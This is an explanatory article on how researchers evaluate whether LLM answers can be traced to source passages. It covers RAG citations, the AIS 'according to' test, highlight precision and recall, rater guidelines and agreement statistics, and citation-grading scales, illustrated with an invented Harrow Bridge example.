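# Evaluating whether LLM answers can be traced to source passages

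## What does it mean to trace an answer to a passage?

In research on large language models (LLMs), attribution means linking generated text to sources that support it. People increasingly use LLMs to answer questions about particular documents, such as company manuals, court filings or web pages, and many of these systems show where an answer came from. Some cite a document, passage or sentence for parts of the answer. Others highlight the exact text in the source that serves as evidence. Evaluating attribution means judging these citations and highlights. An evaluator might ask whether the cited or highlighted text supports the answer, how much of that text the answer needs, or whether the system left out something essential.

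### How a system produces a cited answer

Most of these systems use some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, who joined two components: a retriever that finds relevant text and a generator that writes the answer. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of about 100 words and turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The retriever turned each incoming question into a vector too, and picked out the chunks whose vectors matched it best. The generator then received the question together with those chunks. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

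p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved chunks z. The term p(z | x) reflects how well a chunk matches the question, and p(y | x, z) is how likely the generator is to write y when it has chunk z in front of it.

The formula adds up contributions from several chunks without identifying any one of them as the source. A plain RAG system therefore gives an answer with no citation. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and note that developers have to add a mechanism for references. Of the methods that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve text before writing the answer, and another 18% write the answer first and then look for text to support it. Most of the rest use documents that the user supplies.

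Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes one version of the added mechanism. The software splits a plain text document into sentences, the smallest units the model can cite. The response then pairs pieces of the answer with the exact source text and its position, counted in characters. If the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the claim that the grass is green is cited to characters 0 to 20. In NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about uploaded documents, a reader can hover over a citation to see the full quotation or select it to jump to that place in the source, according to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*.

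Retrieval is also less often a fixed first step now. The model often determines what to search for and where to attach citations, as *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) describes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes agentic RAG from simple one-shot retrieval.

Readers have good reason to check the cited source. A model that retrieves documents can still answer from what it learned in training. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, the 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved chunk contained the answer. An answer can also misrepresent the source it cites. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of models that search the web, 30.6% of citations distorted their sources. Citations can still sway readers. Users in *Search Arena* (2025) tended to favor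 answers with more citations, although *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that people judging answers to scientific questions preferred fewer citations from a more diverse set.

### An invented source about a bridge

A small made-up example shows most of what evaluators measure. The source has ten sentences of five words each, so each sentence is a tenth of the text.

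1. The River Wend floods often.
2. Storms struck the valley twice.
3. Harrow Bridge closed for repairs.
4. It reopened in May 2019.
5. Local schoolchildren attended the ceremony.
6. Traffic soon returned to normal.
7. Repairs cost 12 million dollars.
8. A regional grant covered half.
9. Bridge repairs totaled $12 million.
10. Engineers will inspect it annually.

Suppose someone asks when Harrow Bridge reopened and what the repairs cost. The system answers, "Harrow Bridge reopened in May 2019 after repairs costing 12 million dollars." This answer contains two claims, one about the date and one about the cost. A claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own. Human annotators mark sentences 3, 4 and 7 of the source passage as the text that supports the answer. These sentences are the reference evidence, and an evaluator scores the system's highlights by comparing them with it.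 Sentence 9 also gives the cost, but the annotators leave it out because they have already marked sentence 7.

### The "according to" test

Much of the later work on attribution builds on a definition called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023). By the core test of AIS, a statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s."

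The full definition adds conditions because people rarely write sentences that make sense alone. The system must supply P along with the statement. The listener must be able to interpret the statement in its context, which includes the question and anything earlier in the conversation. Its meaning in that context must be a standalone proposition, which is a declarative sentence that a reader can understand without any context except the time of reading. The listener then applies the "according to" test to that proposition.

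One of their examples is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album. The user asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old." Nobody can check that reply in isolation. In context, it means that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Linguists call this spelled-out version the explicature. The source passage gives Harrison's birth date as February 25, 1943, and the album's release as November 1968, so the listener has to subtract to get his age, which the definition allows. The reply "the band was The Beatles" would fail before anyone checked the source, because it is unclear which band the speaker means.

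The listener is an idealization, and real people bring different amounts of background knowledge to the test. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that lists the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) and a statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy, and it's a judgment call whether such knowledge may count.

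The passage must also cover all of the information in the statement. One answer in the data correctly identified *Carousel* as the musical that the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from, and gave the musical's year as 1945. The source passage named the musical and its writers but not its year, so the raters marked the answer as not attributable.

Source sentences can also depend on context. In the bridge example, a reader who sees only sentence 4, "It reopened in May 2019," cannot tell what reopened, and so cannot agree that, according to this sentence, Harrow Bridge did. The sentence is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even though it has the verb and the date and a system that searches for "reopened" would probably find it. Sentence 3 supplies the name, so the claim about the date passes when the two sentences are read together.

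Gaps like this are common. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) studied how to rewrite a sentence so that it makes sense alone and keeps the same truth conditions. Sentence 4 would become "Harrow Bridge reopened in May 2019." Only about 30% of the Wikipedia sentences they sampled could be understood out of context without edits, and in an early pilot, news and literary writing seemed harder still. Raters notice such gaps but don't always agree about them. Rashkin and colleagues describe an answer about awards won by Ann Veneman whose source passage used only "she" and her surname. Three of five annotators judged the answer unsupported because they could not be sure the passage was about the same person.

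AIS doesn't assess whether the source is true or whether the answer addresses the question. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging facts in the absolute and treat the source as a given, so deciding whether to believe it requires a separate check of its quality. In one of their examples, a user asks in what era the British Invasion in music happened, and the system replies with a list of bands at its forefront. The reply passes because the passage supports the list, even though it doesn't tell the user the era.

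### Attributed question answering as a task

Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, turned the definition into a task on which researchers can compare systems. A system g takes a question x and returns a pair:

g(x) = (a, c)

To trace an answer, an evaluation pairs it with one passage from a fixed collection, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. For example, a question might ask for the order of Netflix's Marvel shows. The answer lists six titles, and the passage is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives the shows with their dates. The answer counts as attributable to the passage if it is interpretable and the passage fully supports it. A system's score is the share of test questions for which most human raters judge the answer attributable to its passage. A trained model can replace the raters, a method known as AutoAIS.

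The usual alternative is to collect correct answers in advance and compare the system's answer with them, without considering a source. Bohnet and colleagues point out that this can undercount good answers, because many questions have several, worded differently or based on different readings of the question. They doubt that anyone could list enough acceptable pairs of answers and paragraphs in advance, since more than one paragraph may also support the same answer, so they prefer to have people rate whatever pair the system returns.

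In the pair format, whether an answer passes can depend on how the collection is divided. The answer in the bridge example passes if c can be the paragraph containing all ten sentences, but fails if c must be a single sentence, because no one sentence supports the whole answer. AIS is more flexible because it lets P be a set of parts, such as sentences 3, 4 and 7.

### Correctness, support, relevance and reliance

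People often say that an answer "checks out" without separating four properties that can come apart.

An answer is correct if it is true, so it can match its source and still be incorrect. For example, if Harrow Bridge reopened in June 2019 but the source gives the wrong month, an answer that repeats that month is false. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer may carry a correct citation.

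AIS tests whether the passage supports the answer. If the system gives the bridge answer and cites only sentences 3 and 4, the citations support the date but not the cost, even if both are true. The background discussion in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) distinguishes a correct answer whose citations do not support its claims from a factual error.

Relevance concerns whether the answer needs all of the marked text. A highlight from sentence 3 to sentence 7 supports the whole answer, but it also includes details about schoolchildren and traffic that the answer does not need. Marking such unneeded text is called over-highlighting. The reply about the British Invasion had a different problem, since it gave adequate evidence for an answer that was beside the point.

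The hardest property to see is reliance, which is whether the model's answer depended on the passage it cites. Wallat and colleagues illustrate it with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and two retrieved documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. A model that cites the first document may have taken the answer from it, or may have produced the answer from its training and then attached a document that agreed. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way. Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalization when a model picks a citation to fit an answer it already had. This can also produce a visibly wrong citation, as when the model cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin".

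In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction between corroborative attribution, which identifies a source that supports the output, and contributive attribution, which identifies training data that influenced it. Which one matters depends on the purpose. Support from a trustworthy source is enough for someone deciding whether to believe that the bridge reopened in May 2019, but someone trying to find out why a model keeps making the same mistake needs to know what influenced it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) goes further and argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a model relied on a source, so researchers have to examine the model's internal workings.

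### Precision, recall and F1

With reference evidence in hand, an evaluator can put numbers on a highlight. Highlight precision is the share of the marked text that is reference evidence, and over-highlighting lowers it. Highlight recall is the share of the reference evidence that the system marked. It falls when there is missing evidence, meaning text that the answer needs and the highlight leaves out. If M is the marked text, R is the reference evidence, and the overlap is the text that belongs to both, then

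precision = overlap / M

recall = overlap / R

where each letter stands for an amount of text. Evaluators can count characters, words or sentences. In the bridge example the choice makes almost no difference, because the sentences are equally long. If a system marks nothing at all, precision has no value, since the formula would divide by zero.

F1 combines the two into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

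F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average does. A system therefore can't earn a high F1 by doing very well on one measure and badly on the other. Precision and recall are defined differently for citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of statements that are supported by their citations taken together.

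Suppose a system highlights only sentence 4. All of the highlighted text is reference evidence, so precision is 1. It covers one of the three reference sentences, so recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. Another system highlights the entire source. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/10, which gives an average of 0.65 but an F1 of about 0.46. The second system scores slightly lower on F1, even though a reader could verify the whole answer from its highlight but neither claim from sentence 4 alone.

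## How do people judge whether a passage supports an answer?

To calculate citation precision or recall, someone first has to read the sources and decide what they support. Researchers usually pay raters to do this, following written guidelines. The guidelines differ on what raters may assume and how they should treat a partly supported sentence, so the same answer can score well in one study and badly in another.

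### Two questions in a fixed order

Rashkin and colleagues turned their "according to" test into two yes/no questions. The rater first sees the answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decides whether all of the information in the answer is clear. If so, the rater then sees the source and decides whether it fully supports that information. Raters can also flag an item that is too garbled to judge.

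Raters first read the answer without the source because people tend to read forgivingly. A rater who could see the text about the bridge might read "It reopened then" and fill in May 2019 without noticing that the answer never gives a date.

Five raters from a team of nine full-time annotators judged each item, and the majority decided the rating. During a pilot round, the annotators had to justify every rating in writing. For conversational questions, the average time per item fell from more than six minutes in the pilot to 73 seconds by the end.

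The results give the percentage of answers that are clear and the percentage of those clear answers that the source supports. These figures are easy to misread separately. One small model without special training scored 82.6% on support, not far below the 87.9% for a version that the researchers had trained for the task. But only 43% of the untrained version's answers were clear, compared with 99% of the trained version's. Counting all answers, about 36% of the untrained version's were both clear and supported, compared with 87% of the trained version's.

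### Full, partial or no support

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) studied search engines that write answers with citations to web pages. They treated each sentence of an answer as one statement. Annotators first removed sentences that needed no citation, then opened each cited page and judged whether it gave full, partial or no support to its sentence. The partial label separates a page that covers most of a sentence from one that covers none of it, which a yes/no label cannot do. If a sentence had several citations, annotators also judged whether the pages together fully supported it.

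Two scores follow from these labels:

citation recall = fully supported statements / statements that need a citation

citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P counts partially supporting citations, but only when a statement's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. If one cited page supports the claim about the heart and another supports the claim about cholesterol, both citations count, because a system should not lose points for combining sources.

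People's judgment of whether a page supports the bridge answer depends heavily on the pages cited alongside it. The answer is a single sentence giving the date and the cost. Suppose page A contains sentences 1 to 6 of the source, page B contains sentences 7 to 10, page C contains the whole text, and page D is about something else.

| Pages cited | Labels | Full support together? | Citation recall | Citation precision |
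|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | partial, partial | yes | 1 | 2/2 |
| A | partial | no | 0 | 0/1 |
| C and A | full, partial | yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| C and D | full, none | yes | 1 | 1/2 |

Page A has the same content and label in three of the rows, but it gets credit only when the system cites it with page B. When the system cites page A alone, both scores are zero, even though a reader could confirm the date on that page. When the system cites it with page C, page A gets no more credit than page D, which is irrelevant.

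### What Liu and colleagues found in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They gave each engine 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. The 34 annotators came from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and had passed a qualification test. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

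YouChat lowered the average citation recall considerably, with a recall of 11.1%. The other three engines ranged from 58.7% to 68.7% and averaged 65%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%.

Annotators also rated how helpful each answer was, and the engines with more precise citations tended to get lower ratings. The correlation was −0.96, but it is uncertain because the study covered only four engines. The researchers attribute it to some engines copying closely from web pages, which made the text easy to support but not always relevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

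These results are now a historical baseline for early products. The labels and formulas have lasted longer, and many later studies adapted them.

### Asking for the evidence as well as the label

*Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes SALAD, a dataset of 3,857 sentences from answers to questions on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Three raters compared each sentence with a set of documents and labeled it "supported", "partially supported" or "not supported". For the first two labels, they also picked the smallest set of document sentences that supported the answer sentence, to show what they based the label on. In partially supported sentences, they marked the words that lacked support.

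This makes a judgment easier to check and gives evaluators the reference evidence they need to score highlights. But the smallest set isn't always unique. For the bridge answer, either sentences 3, 4 and 7 or sentences 3, 4 and 9 would be enough, so two careful raters could agree on the label but return different evidence.

Raters also make plain mistakes. Chen and colleagues reread a sample of the sentences marked as unsupported and attributed about 14% of them to annotation error.

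### Asking separately about contradiction

A source can support one part of a statement and contradict another. Liu and colleagues' definition of partial support includes this case, as well as pages that support one part and don't mention the rest. But their annotators could also choose a separate option for a page that both supports and refutes the statement.

In *Where did you get that?*, Conroy and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to judge support and contradiction separately. They studied summaries written for analysts, who have to know the source of everything they report. Annotators saw a summary sentence with three source sentences. They first chose full, partial or no support, or "unclear", and then answered yes or no to whether the source text refuted the summary.

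The two answers can combine as full support with a refutation. In one example from the guidelines, a summary sentence describes the arrest of 17 Chinese nationals with 274 protected turtles. Two source sentences support it completely, but the third is about a different case, involving 13 fishermen and nearly 80 turtles.

That is a loose sense of "refute", since both arrests could have happened. The guidelines encourage it by treating a near miss as a possible refutation and telling annotators to use their best judgment. On the same set of cybersecurity summaries, one annotator marked 16 refutations, another marked 3 and the third marked none. Most of the cases involved source sentences on a related topic. A separate question about contradiction is a good idea, but contradiction needs a narrower definition, such as that the source and the statement cannot both be true.

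### What may a rater assume?

Raters can usually tell what a pronoun in an answer refers to by looking at the question. In the guidelines of Liu and colleagues, one query is about exaggerating in a letter of recommendation, and the answer begins "Yes, it is wrong." Annotators had to work out what "it" meant from the query and the rest of the answer before considering the cited pages.

Names and pronouns in the source cause more trouble, as in the Ann Veneman example. Another question from Rashkin and colleagues was about a charity that John Mayer works for, and the source described a fund created by "mayer". The regular raters accepted the source, but two of the researchers, acting as experts, did not. The answer gave the full name and the source's sentence about the fund gave only the surname, which left some doubt that they meant the same person. Similarly, page B in the bridge example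 mentions "bridge repairs" without naming Harrow Bridge, so a strict rater might say that it gives no support on its own.

People can't judge support without making some inferences. B and colleagues give the example of a summary sentence that reads "Some countries have passed laws to protect the turtles." One source sentence describes Mexican penalties for poaching, and another reports that a Malaysian court jailed fishermen for poaching protected turtles. Neither mentions a law being passed, but jailing people for poaching implies that there is a law against it, and under the guidelines this counts as full support.

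Studies also differ in how much background knowledge they let raters use. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys. In *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) told raters that a source need not state certain common-sense facts. One claim in their data is that baking soda or calcium carbonate will raise the pH of water. The source says that alkalis do this and names baking soda, but doesn't mention calcium carbonate. The rater marked the support as complete, presumably knowing that calcium carbonate is an alkali.

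Some statements may not need a citation. Liu and colleagues wanted one for every statement about the outside world, including "The sky is blue" and a claim about how many breaths LeBron James took in February 2023. They exempted questions, commands, hypothetical scenarios and statements about the speaker. Annotators in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of answers about video and audio, also exempted reasoning steps and general knowledge such as "Cars are vehicles".

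The choice changes recall. Suppose the bridge answer has full support and the system adds, "Bridges need regular repairs," without a citation. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, recall falls from 1 to 1/2. If raters may discard the sentence as general knowledge, recall stays at 1.

### What do experts judge differently?

Malaviya and colleagues recruited 484 people with formal education and at least three years' work in one of 32 fields. These experts wrote questions from their professional experience and judged AI-generated answers to them, sentence by sentence. They rated whether the source supported each claim, whether the claim was correct, whether it needed a citation and whether they considered the source reliable.

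Subject knowledge adds most to the last of these. Around 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law had incomplete support, and about 51% of medical claims cited sources that the experts did not rate as reliable. A rater who only checks whether the page supports the claim would miss the reliability problem, and a patient reading the answer might too. The experts also considered 17–22% of claims not worth citing, a much larger share than Liu and colleagues exempted.

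No lay raters judged the same claims, so the study can't show whether experts are stricter about support itself. Two smaller comparisons had opposite results. B and colleagues had general analysts and cybersecurity specialists judge cybersecurity summaries, and the specialists chose "full support" more often. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, the experts were more critical than the regular raters.

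The likely reason is that the two studies used different kinds of experts. A cybersecurity specialist can fill gaps in a technical source from memory, perhaps without noticing. The experts in the other study specialized in attribution and were looking for those gaps. Both comparisons are small, so this explanation is plausible but not established. It suggests that experts need clear instructions about background knowledge at least as much as other raters do.

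### How far do raters agree?

Liu and colleagues had three people annotate 250 of the answers. Any two of them agreed 82.0% of the time on how well a citation supported its statement, and 82.2% of the time on whether several citations together gave full support. Wan and colleagues report 86.1% agreement on support and compare it favorably with Liu and colleagues' 82.2%.

These figures come from rather different tasks. Wan and colleagues first split sentences into single claims, called atomic facts, and replaced pronouns with names. Annotators then decided whether the cited video or audio segments supported each fact, and ticked only the segments that were strictly necessary. A short, self-contained fact should be easier to judge than a long sentence.

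Choosing which facts to check was harder, and agreement was only 73.7%. The researchers kept any fact that at least one of the two annotators had selected, which added 216 facts, or 15.2% of the data. Liu and colleagues report 94.6% agreement on the similar question of which sentences need a citation, but their rule left annotators much less to decide because almost every sentence needed a citation.

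That last figure also shows why raw agreement can overstate how reliable raters are. If nearly every item has the same correct label, raters will agree most of the time even if they barely read the items. In the data of Chen and colleagues, the answers from WebGPT, a model trained to answer from web pages, were 95% supported, 2% partially supported and 3% unsupported. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.02² + 0.03²). For a weaker model, Alpaca, the split was 61%, 7% and 32%, so raters labeling at random in those proportions would agree only about 48% of the time.

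Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement of 90% would give an alpha of roughly 0 on the WebGPT answers but about 0.8 on the Alpaca answers.

Real ratings show the same effect. Rashkin and colleagues' raters agreed 95% of the time on whether descriptions of tables were clear and 93% of the time on whether chatbot replies were clear, but the alphas were 0.84 and 0.60. Almost all of the chatbot replies were clear, so raters were more likely to agree on them by chance. On whether sources supported the text, alpha ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets. Chen and colleagues report 0.71 for their three support labels.

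Liu and colleagues don't correct their 82.2% agreement figure for chance, and how far it exceeds chance depends on how often raters said yes. Alpha would be about 0.64 if raters said yes half the time, but about 0.44 if they said yes 80% of the time.

Even a good alpha shows only that raters are consistent with one another. They may all be too lenient, as they perhaps were in the John Mayer case. Individual raters in that study agreed with each other 80% of the time on whether news summaries were clear, but with the experts only 60% of the time, for an alpha of −0.04.

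### Is "partial support" one category?

Researchers treat partial support differently. Rashkin and colleagues used a yes/no test in which it counted as a failure. Chen and colleagues collected it as a separate label, then merged it with "not supported" when they tested automatic methods. In one of the tasks of B and colleagues, it counted as support, which they defined as the source backing some or all of the statement. In the data of Chen and colleagues, 59% of sentences were supported and 6% partially supported, so the headline figure could be 59% or 65%, depending on whether partial support is included.

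The label "partial" also covers different problems. Suppose the page cited for the bridge answer confirms the date. A rater could label that page "partial" in any of three cases. The page may not mention the cost, in which case the reader needs another source. It may say that the repairs cost 15 million dollars, in which case either the answer or the page is wrong. Or the cost may be on a second page that the system also cites, in which case nothing is missing.

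Splitting the sentence into claims solves much of this problem. People can then mark the date as supported and the cost as unsupported, contradicted or supported elsewhere. Wan and colleagues take this approach, but their yes/no question still doesn't distinguish passages that contradict a claim from passages that don't address it. Splitting also costs more, which is why Malaviya and colleagues decided against using units smaller than sentences.

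Some claims remain only partly supported no matter how finely one divides the text. In one of the cybersecurity summaries, the source described a network compromise as "likely" and the summary called it "highly likely". The summary's claim is somewhat too strong, but there is no separate unsupported claim to remove, so a rater has to decide how much exaggeration to accept.

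## How is the relevance of highlighted text rated?

Support labels are a poor measure of highlight quality. If a system marks the entire source about Harrow Bridge, a rater can correctly choose "full support", but a reader still has to search ten sentences for the evidence. Some researchers therefore grade the marked text instead of the answer. Depending on the scale, the grade reflects whether the text is relevant, whether the evidence is complete, or a mixture of the two.

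### Good, medium and bad evidence

Riaz, Riloff and Surdeanu (2025), in *Say Less, Mean More*, used a three-point scale. Their software finds sentences in retrieved documents that bear on a question and highlights them before an LLM reads the documents. A human evaluator rated the highlights for 40 questions, 20 from a multiple-choice science test called ARC-Challenge and 20 from PubHealth, a collection of claims about public health. The scores have these meanings:

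- **1 (good):** There are enough sentences that directly address the question, and the highlight doesn't overlook anything nearby that changes their meaning.
- **0.5 (medium):** The sentences come from relevant passages and may let a reader infer the answer, but they don't support it explicitly.
- **0 (bad):** The sentences are irrelevant, or they are on a related subject but give no meaningful support.

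One good highlight was for a question about the atomic mass of an atom with 20 protons and 21 neutrons. The highlighted sentences explain that the mass number is the total number of protons and neutrons, and that an atom's mass is roughly that number of atomic mass units. Neither sentence gives the answer, but a reader can work it out from them.

A highlight is also bad if it seems to support a claim but leaves out a nearby negation. Suppose a source said, "The council promised to reopen the bridge in May. It did not." Highlighting only the first sentence would score 0, even though that sentence is on the right subject. The rater therefore has to read the text around the highlight too.

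The scale is less clear about how to rate highlights with unneeded text. Its description of a bad highlight covers those that include completely irrelevant sentences, but it sets no maximum length for a good one. Yet one highlight rated medium, for a claim about a Japanese law on obesity, includes a sentence about a minimum body mass index for models, which appears to describe a different law.

Which dataset scores better also depends on how one summarizes the ratings. For ARC-Challenge, the evaluator rated 6 highlights as bad, 10 as medium and 4 as good. For PubHealth, the counts were 8, 4 and 8. ARC-Challenge has the larger share rated at least medium (70% against 60%), but PubHealth has the higher average (0.50 against 0.45).

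### Do highlights help the reader?

A highlight can contain the right evidence and still be hard to use. In *SEMQA*, Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) had people rate "attribution helpfulness". Their systems built answers partly from exact quotations, colored to match the same words in the sources. Raters indicated on a five-level scale how much they agreed that the attributions "are helpful for evaluating" the answer's correctness. They separately judged whether the attributions fully supported the answer.

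Three people rated each of 100 outputs per system, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. They found the attributions in the color-coded answers significantly more helpful than those in answers that paraphrased the sources and cited them by number. They also needed less than half as much time per word with the color-coded answers. But the color-coded answers copied the sources' wording, which itself makes checking easier, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the highlights.

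In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), 91.75% of annotators found highlights in a source article at least somewhat helpful for their task. The researchers caution that the highlights could have biased the annotators, even though the instructions presented them only as suggestions. Helpfulness ratings in general have this weakness, because a rater who trusts a highlight may stop reading there and miss what it leaves out.

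### Grading citations from 1 to 5

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) graded citations instead of highlights, but their scale also covers missing and unneeded evidence. They object to the common practice of judging citations by entailment alone, where a person or a trained model looks only at the cited source and decides, usually with a yes or no, whether the statement follows from it.

In one of their examples, a response about Newton's first law cites a science fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the statement, so the citation passes a yes/no test, even if the system could have cited a physics book. Such a test can also be too harsh on partial support, which may be the best available in the retrieved passages.

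Xu and colleagues therefore let the evaluator see everything the model had in front of it:

rating = f(C; S, R, Q)

C is the set of citations on a sentence, S is all the retrieved passages, R is the whole response, and Q is the question. An entailment test uses only C and the sentence.

Annotators first decide where each sentence came from. In the benchmark, 87% of sentences drew on the retrieved passages. The others repeated the question, reasoned from earlier sentences or relied on the model's own knowledge, and annotators did not rate their citations. For the remaining sentences, annotators then edit the citations. They can delete one that is misleading, redundant or worse than another available source. They can also add one to supply missing evidence, replace a weaker source or make the sentence more credible. Finally, they rate the original citations:

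| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Full support, with no unnecessary, misleading or missing citations |
| 4 | Mostly supported, with perhaps one relevant citation missing or one slightly unnecessary |
| 3 | A few noticeable citations missing, or several unnecessary or inaccurate |
| 2 | Central claims left without support, or citations that seriously undermine the sentence |
| 1 | No support, or only inaccurate, irrelevant or misleading citations |

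A rating of 3 can mean that a system cited too little evidence or too much. If each sentence about the bridge were a separate passage, a system that cited sentences 4 and 7 could get a 3 for leaving out the name of the bridge, and one that cited sentences 1 to 8 could get a 3 for unnecessary citations. The edits distinguish the two cases, because the first set of citations needs an addition and the second needs deletions.

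The benchmark, CiteBench, contains 3,948 questions. For the human ratings, Xu and colleagues had four models each answer 300 questions, for a total of 1,200 responses. Three annotators rated each response independently, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.774. About 62% of the ratings were 5.

The researchers also built an automatic grader by prompting GPT-4o to follow the same steps. It combines two ratings. GPT-4o gives one directly after listing its edits, and a formula calculates the other from the edits:

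rating = b + Σ d(k) × share(k)

Here, share(k) is the fraction of edits of type k, d(k) is the effect of that type on the rating, and b is a constant. Xu and colleagues estimated the effects from human ratings of 200 responses. Additions lowered the rating more than the corresponding deletions did, so the annotators apparently minded a missing citation more than an unneeded one.

On the other 1,000 responses, the grader's ratings of individual sentences correlated at 0.731 with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. AutoAIS, which uses an entailment model, reached 0.409. Some of that gap probably comes from using a stronger model, since a method that used GPT-4o to judge only support reached 0.607.

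The comparison also favors the new grader because it followed nearly the same guidelines as the annotators, while the other methods measured something narrower. When Xu and colleagues excluded sentences without citations, the new grader's correlation fell to 0.469, so much of its agreement with the annotators may come from detecting that a sentence has no citation.

### Separate scores for relevance and coverage

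Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, used an LLM judge to score relevance and coverage separately, each from 0 to 5. They trained a model to answer questions about long documents given as page images. The model quotes its evidence, and software finds the matching regions on the pages. The judge, a language model prompted to grade outputs, then compares those regions with a reference answer.

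| Score | Evidence relevance | Evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A region clearly contains the exact fact behind the reference answer | The regions together contain everything the reference answer requires |
| 3 | The regions are on topic but don't pinpoint the fact | About half is present |
| 1 | No description | Only a small part is present |
| 0 | The regions are irrelevant, or there is no evidence | Key pieces are missing, or there is no evidence |

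If the answer consists of a single fact, coverage is 5 when the necessary region is present and 0 when it isn't. The judge also scores the correctness of the answer, a, from 0 to 5. The reward for training is

reward = (a / 5) × (relevance + coverage) / 10

A completely wrong answer therefore gets a reward of 0, however good its evidence is. Suppose a system gives the correct bridge answer and marks sentences 3 and 4. Relevance is 5 because they include the exact date, but coverage is 3 because the cost is missing, so the reward is 0.8. If the system marks sentences 3, 4 and 7, both scores are 5 and the reward is 1. On a literal reading, the reward is also 1 if it marks the whole source, because the relevance score depends on whether the evidence includes the right text, and unneeded text doesn't lower it.

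The training results are consistent with that incentive. The average number of citations per response rose from 2.1 to 4.6. The model found more of the necessary evidence (51%, up from 40%), but the share of its citations that matched the annotators' evidence fell from 38% to 26%.

However, at least some of the extra citations were useful. On questions where the trained model cited more regions, its average relevance rating from a different judge rose from 52 to 60 out of 100. That judge used a single scale from CiteVQA, the benchmark on which Liu, Zhang and Xiao tested the model. The scale penalizes unneeded text, since a 5 requires flawless evidence with nothing extra. But a 3 can mean that the evidence includes too much or too little, the same ambiguity as a 3 in CiteEval.

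### Rating the proportion that is relevant

A more direct approach is to rate how much of the marked text is relevant. The closest published measure comes from INEX, a campaign that tested search engines on XML documents. XML markup divides a document into nested parts, such as sections and paragraphs. The search engine had to find a part of the right size, since the useful paragraph could be hard to spot in a whole article. Piwowarski, Trotman and Lalmas describe how the ratings changed in *Sound and Complete Relevance Assessment for XML Retrieval*.

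In 2002, assessors labeled each part as "no coverage", "too large", "too small" or "exact coverage". Some misunderstood the labels. If they expected to find the answer in a section, they called a subsection too small even when it contained everything the user needed.

The organizers then introduced two scales with four grades each. Exhaustivity measured how fully a part covered the topic, and specificity measured how closely it kept to the topic. These scales were hard to use consistently. When two assessors independently judged the same 12 topics in 2004, exact agreement on the pair of grades was only 0.16.

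From 2005, assessors stopped grading specificity. They marked all of the relevant text in a document, and software did the rest:

specificity = relevant characters in a part / all characters in that part

Piwowarski and colleagues report that agreement improved with each change to the procedure. They estimate that the older method would have taken 15 hours per topic in 2005, compared with 11 for the new one.

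A person can estimate the same proportion without marking every relevant character. The following five-point scale is an illustration, not a published instrument:

- **5:** All of the highlighted text is relevant.
- **4:** Most of it is relevant (more than 60%).
- **3:** About half is relevant (40% to 60%).
- **2:** Little of it is relevant (less than 40%).
- **1:** None of it is relevant.

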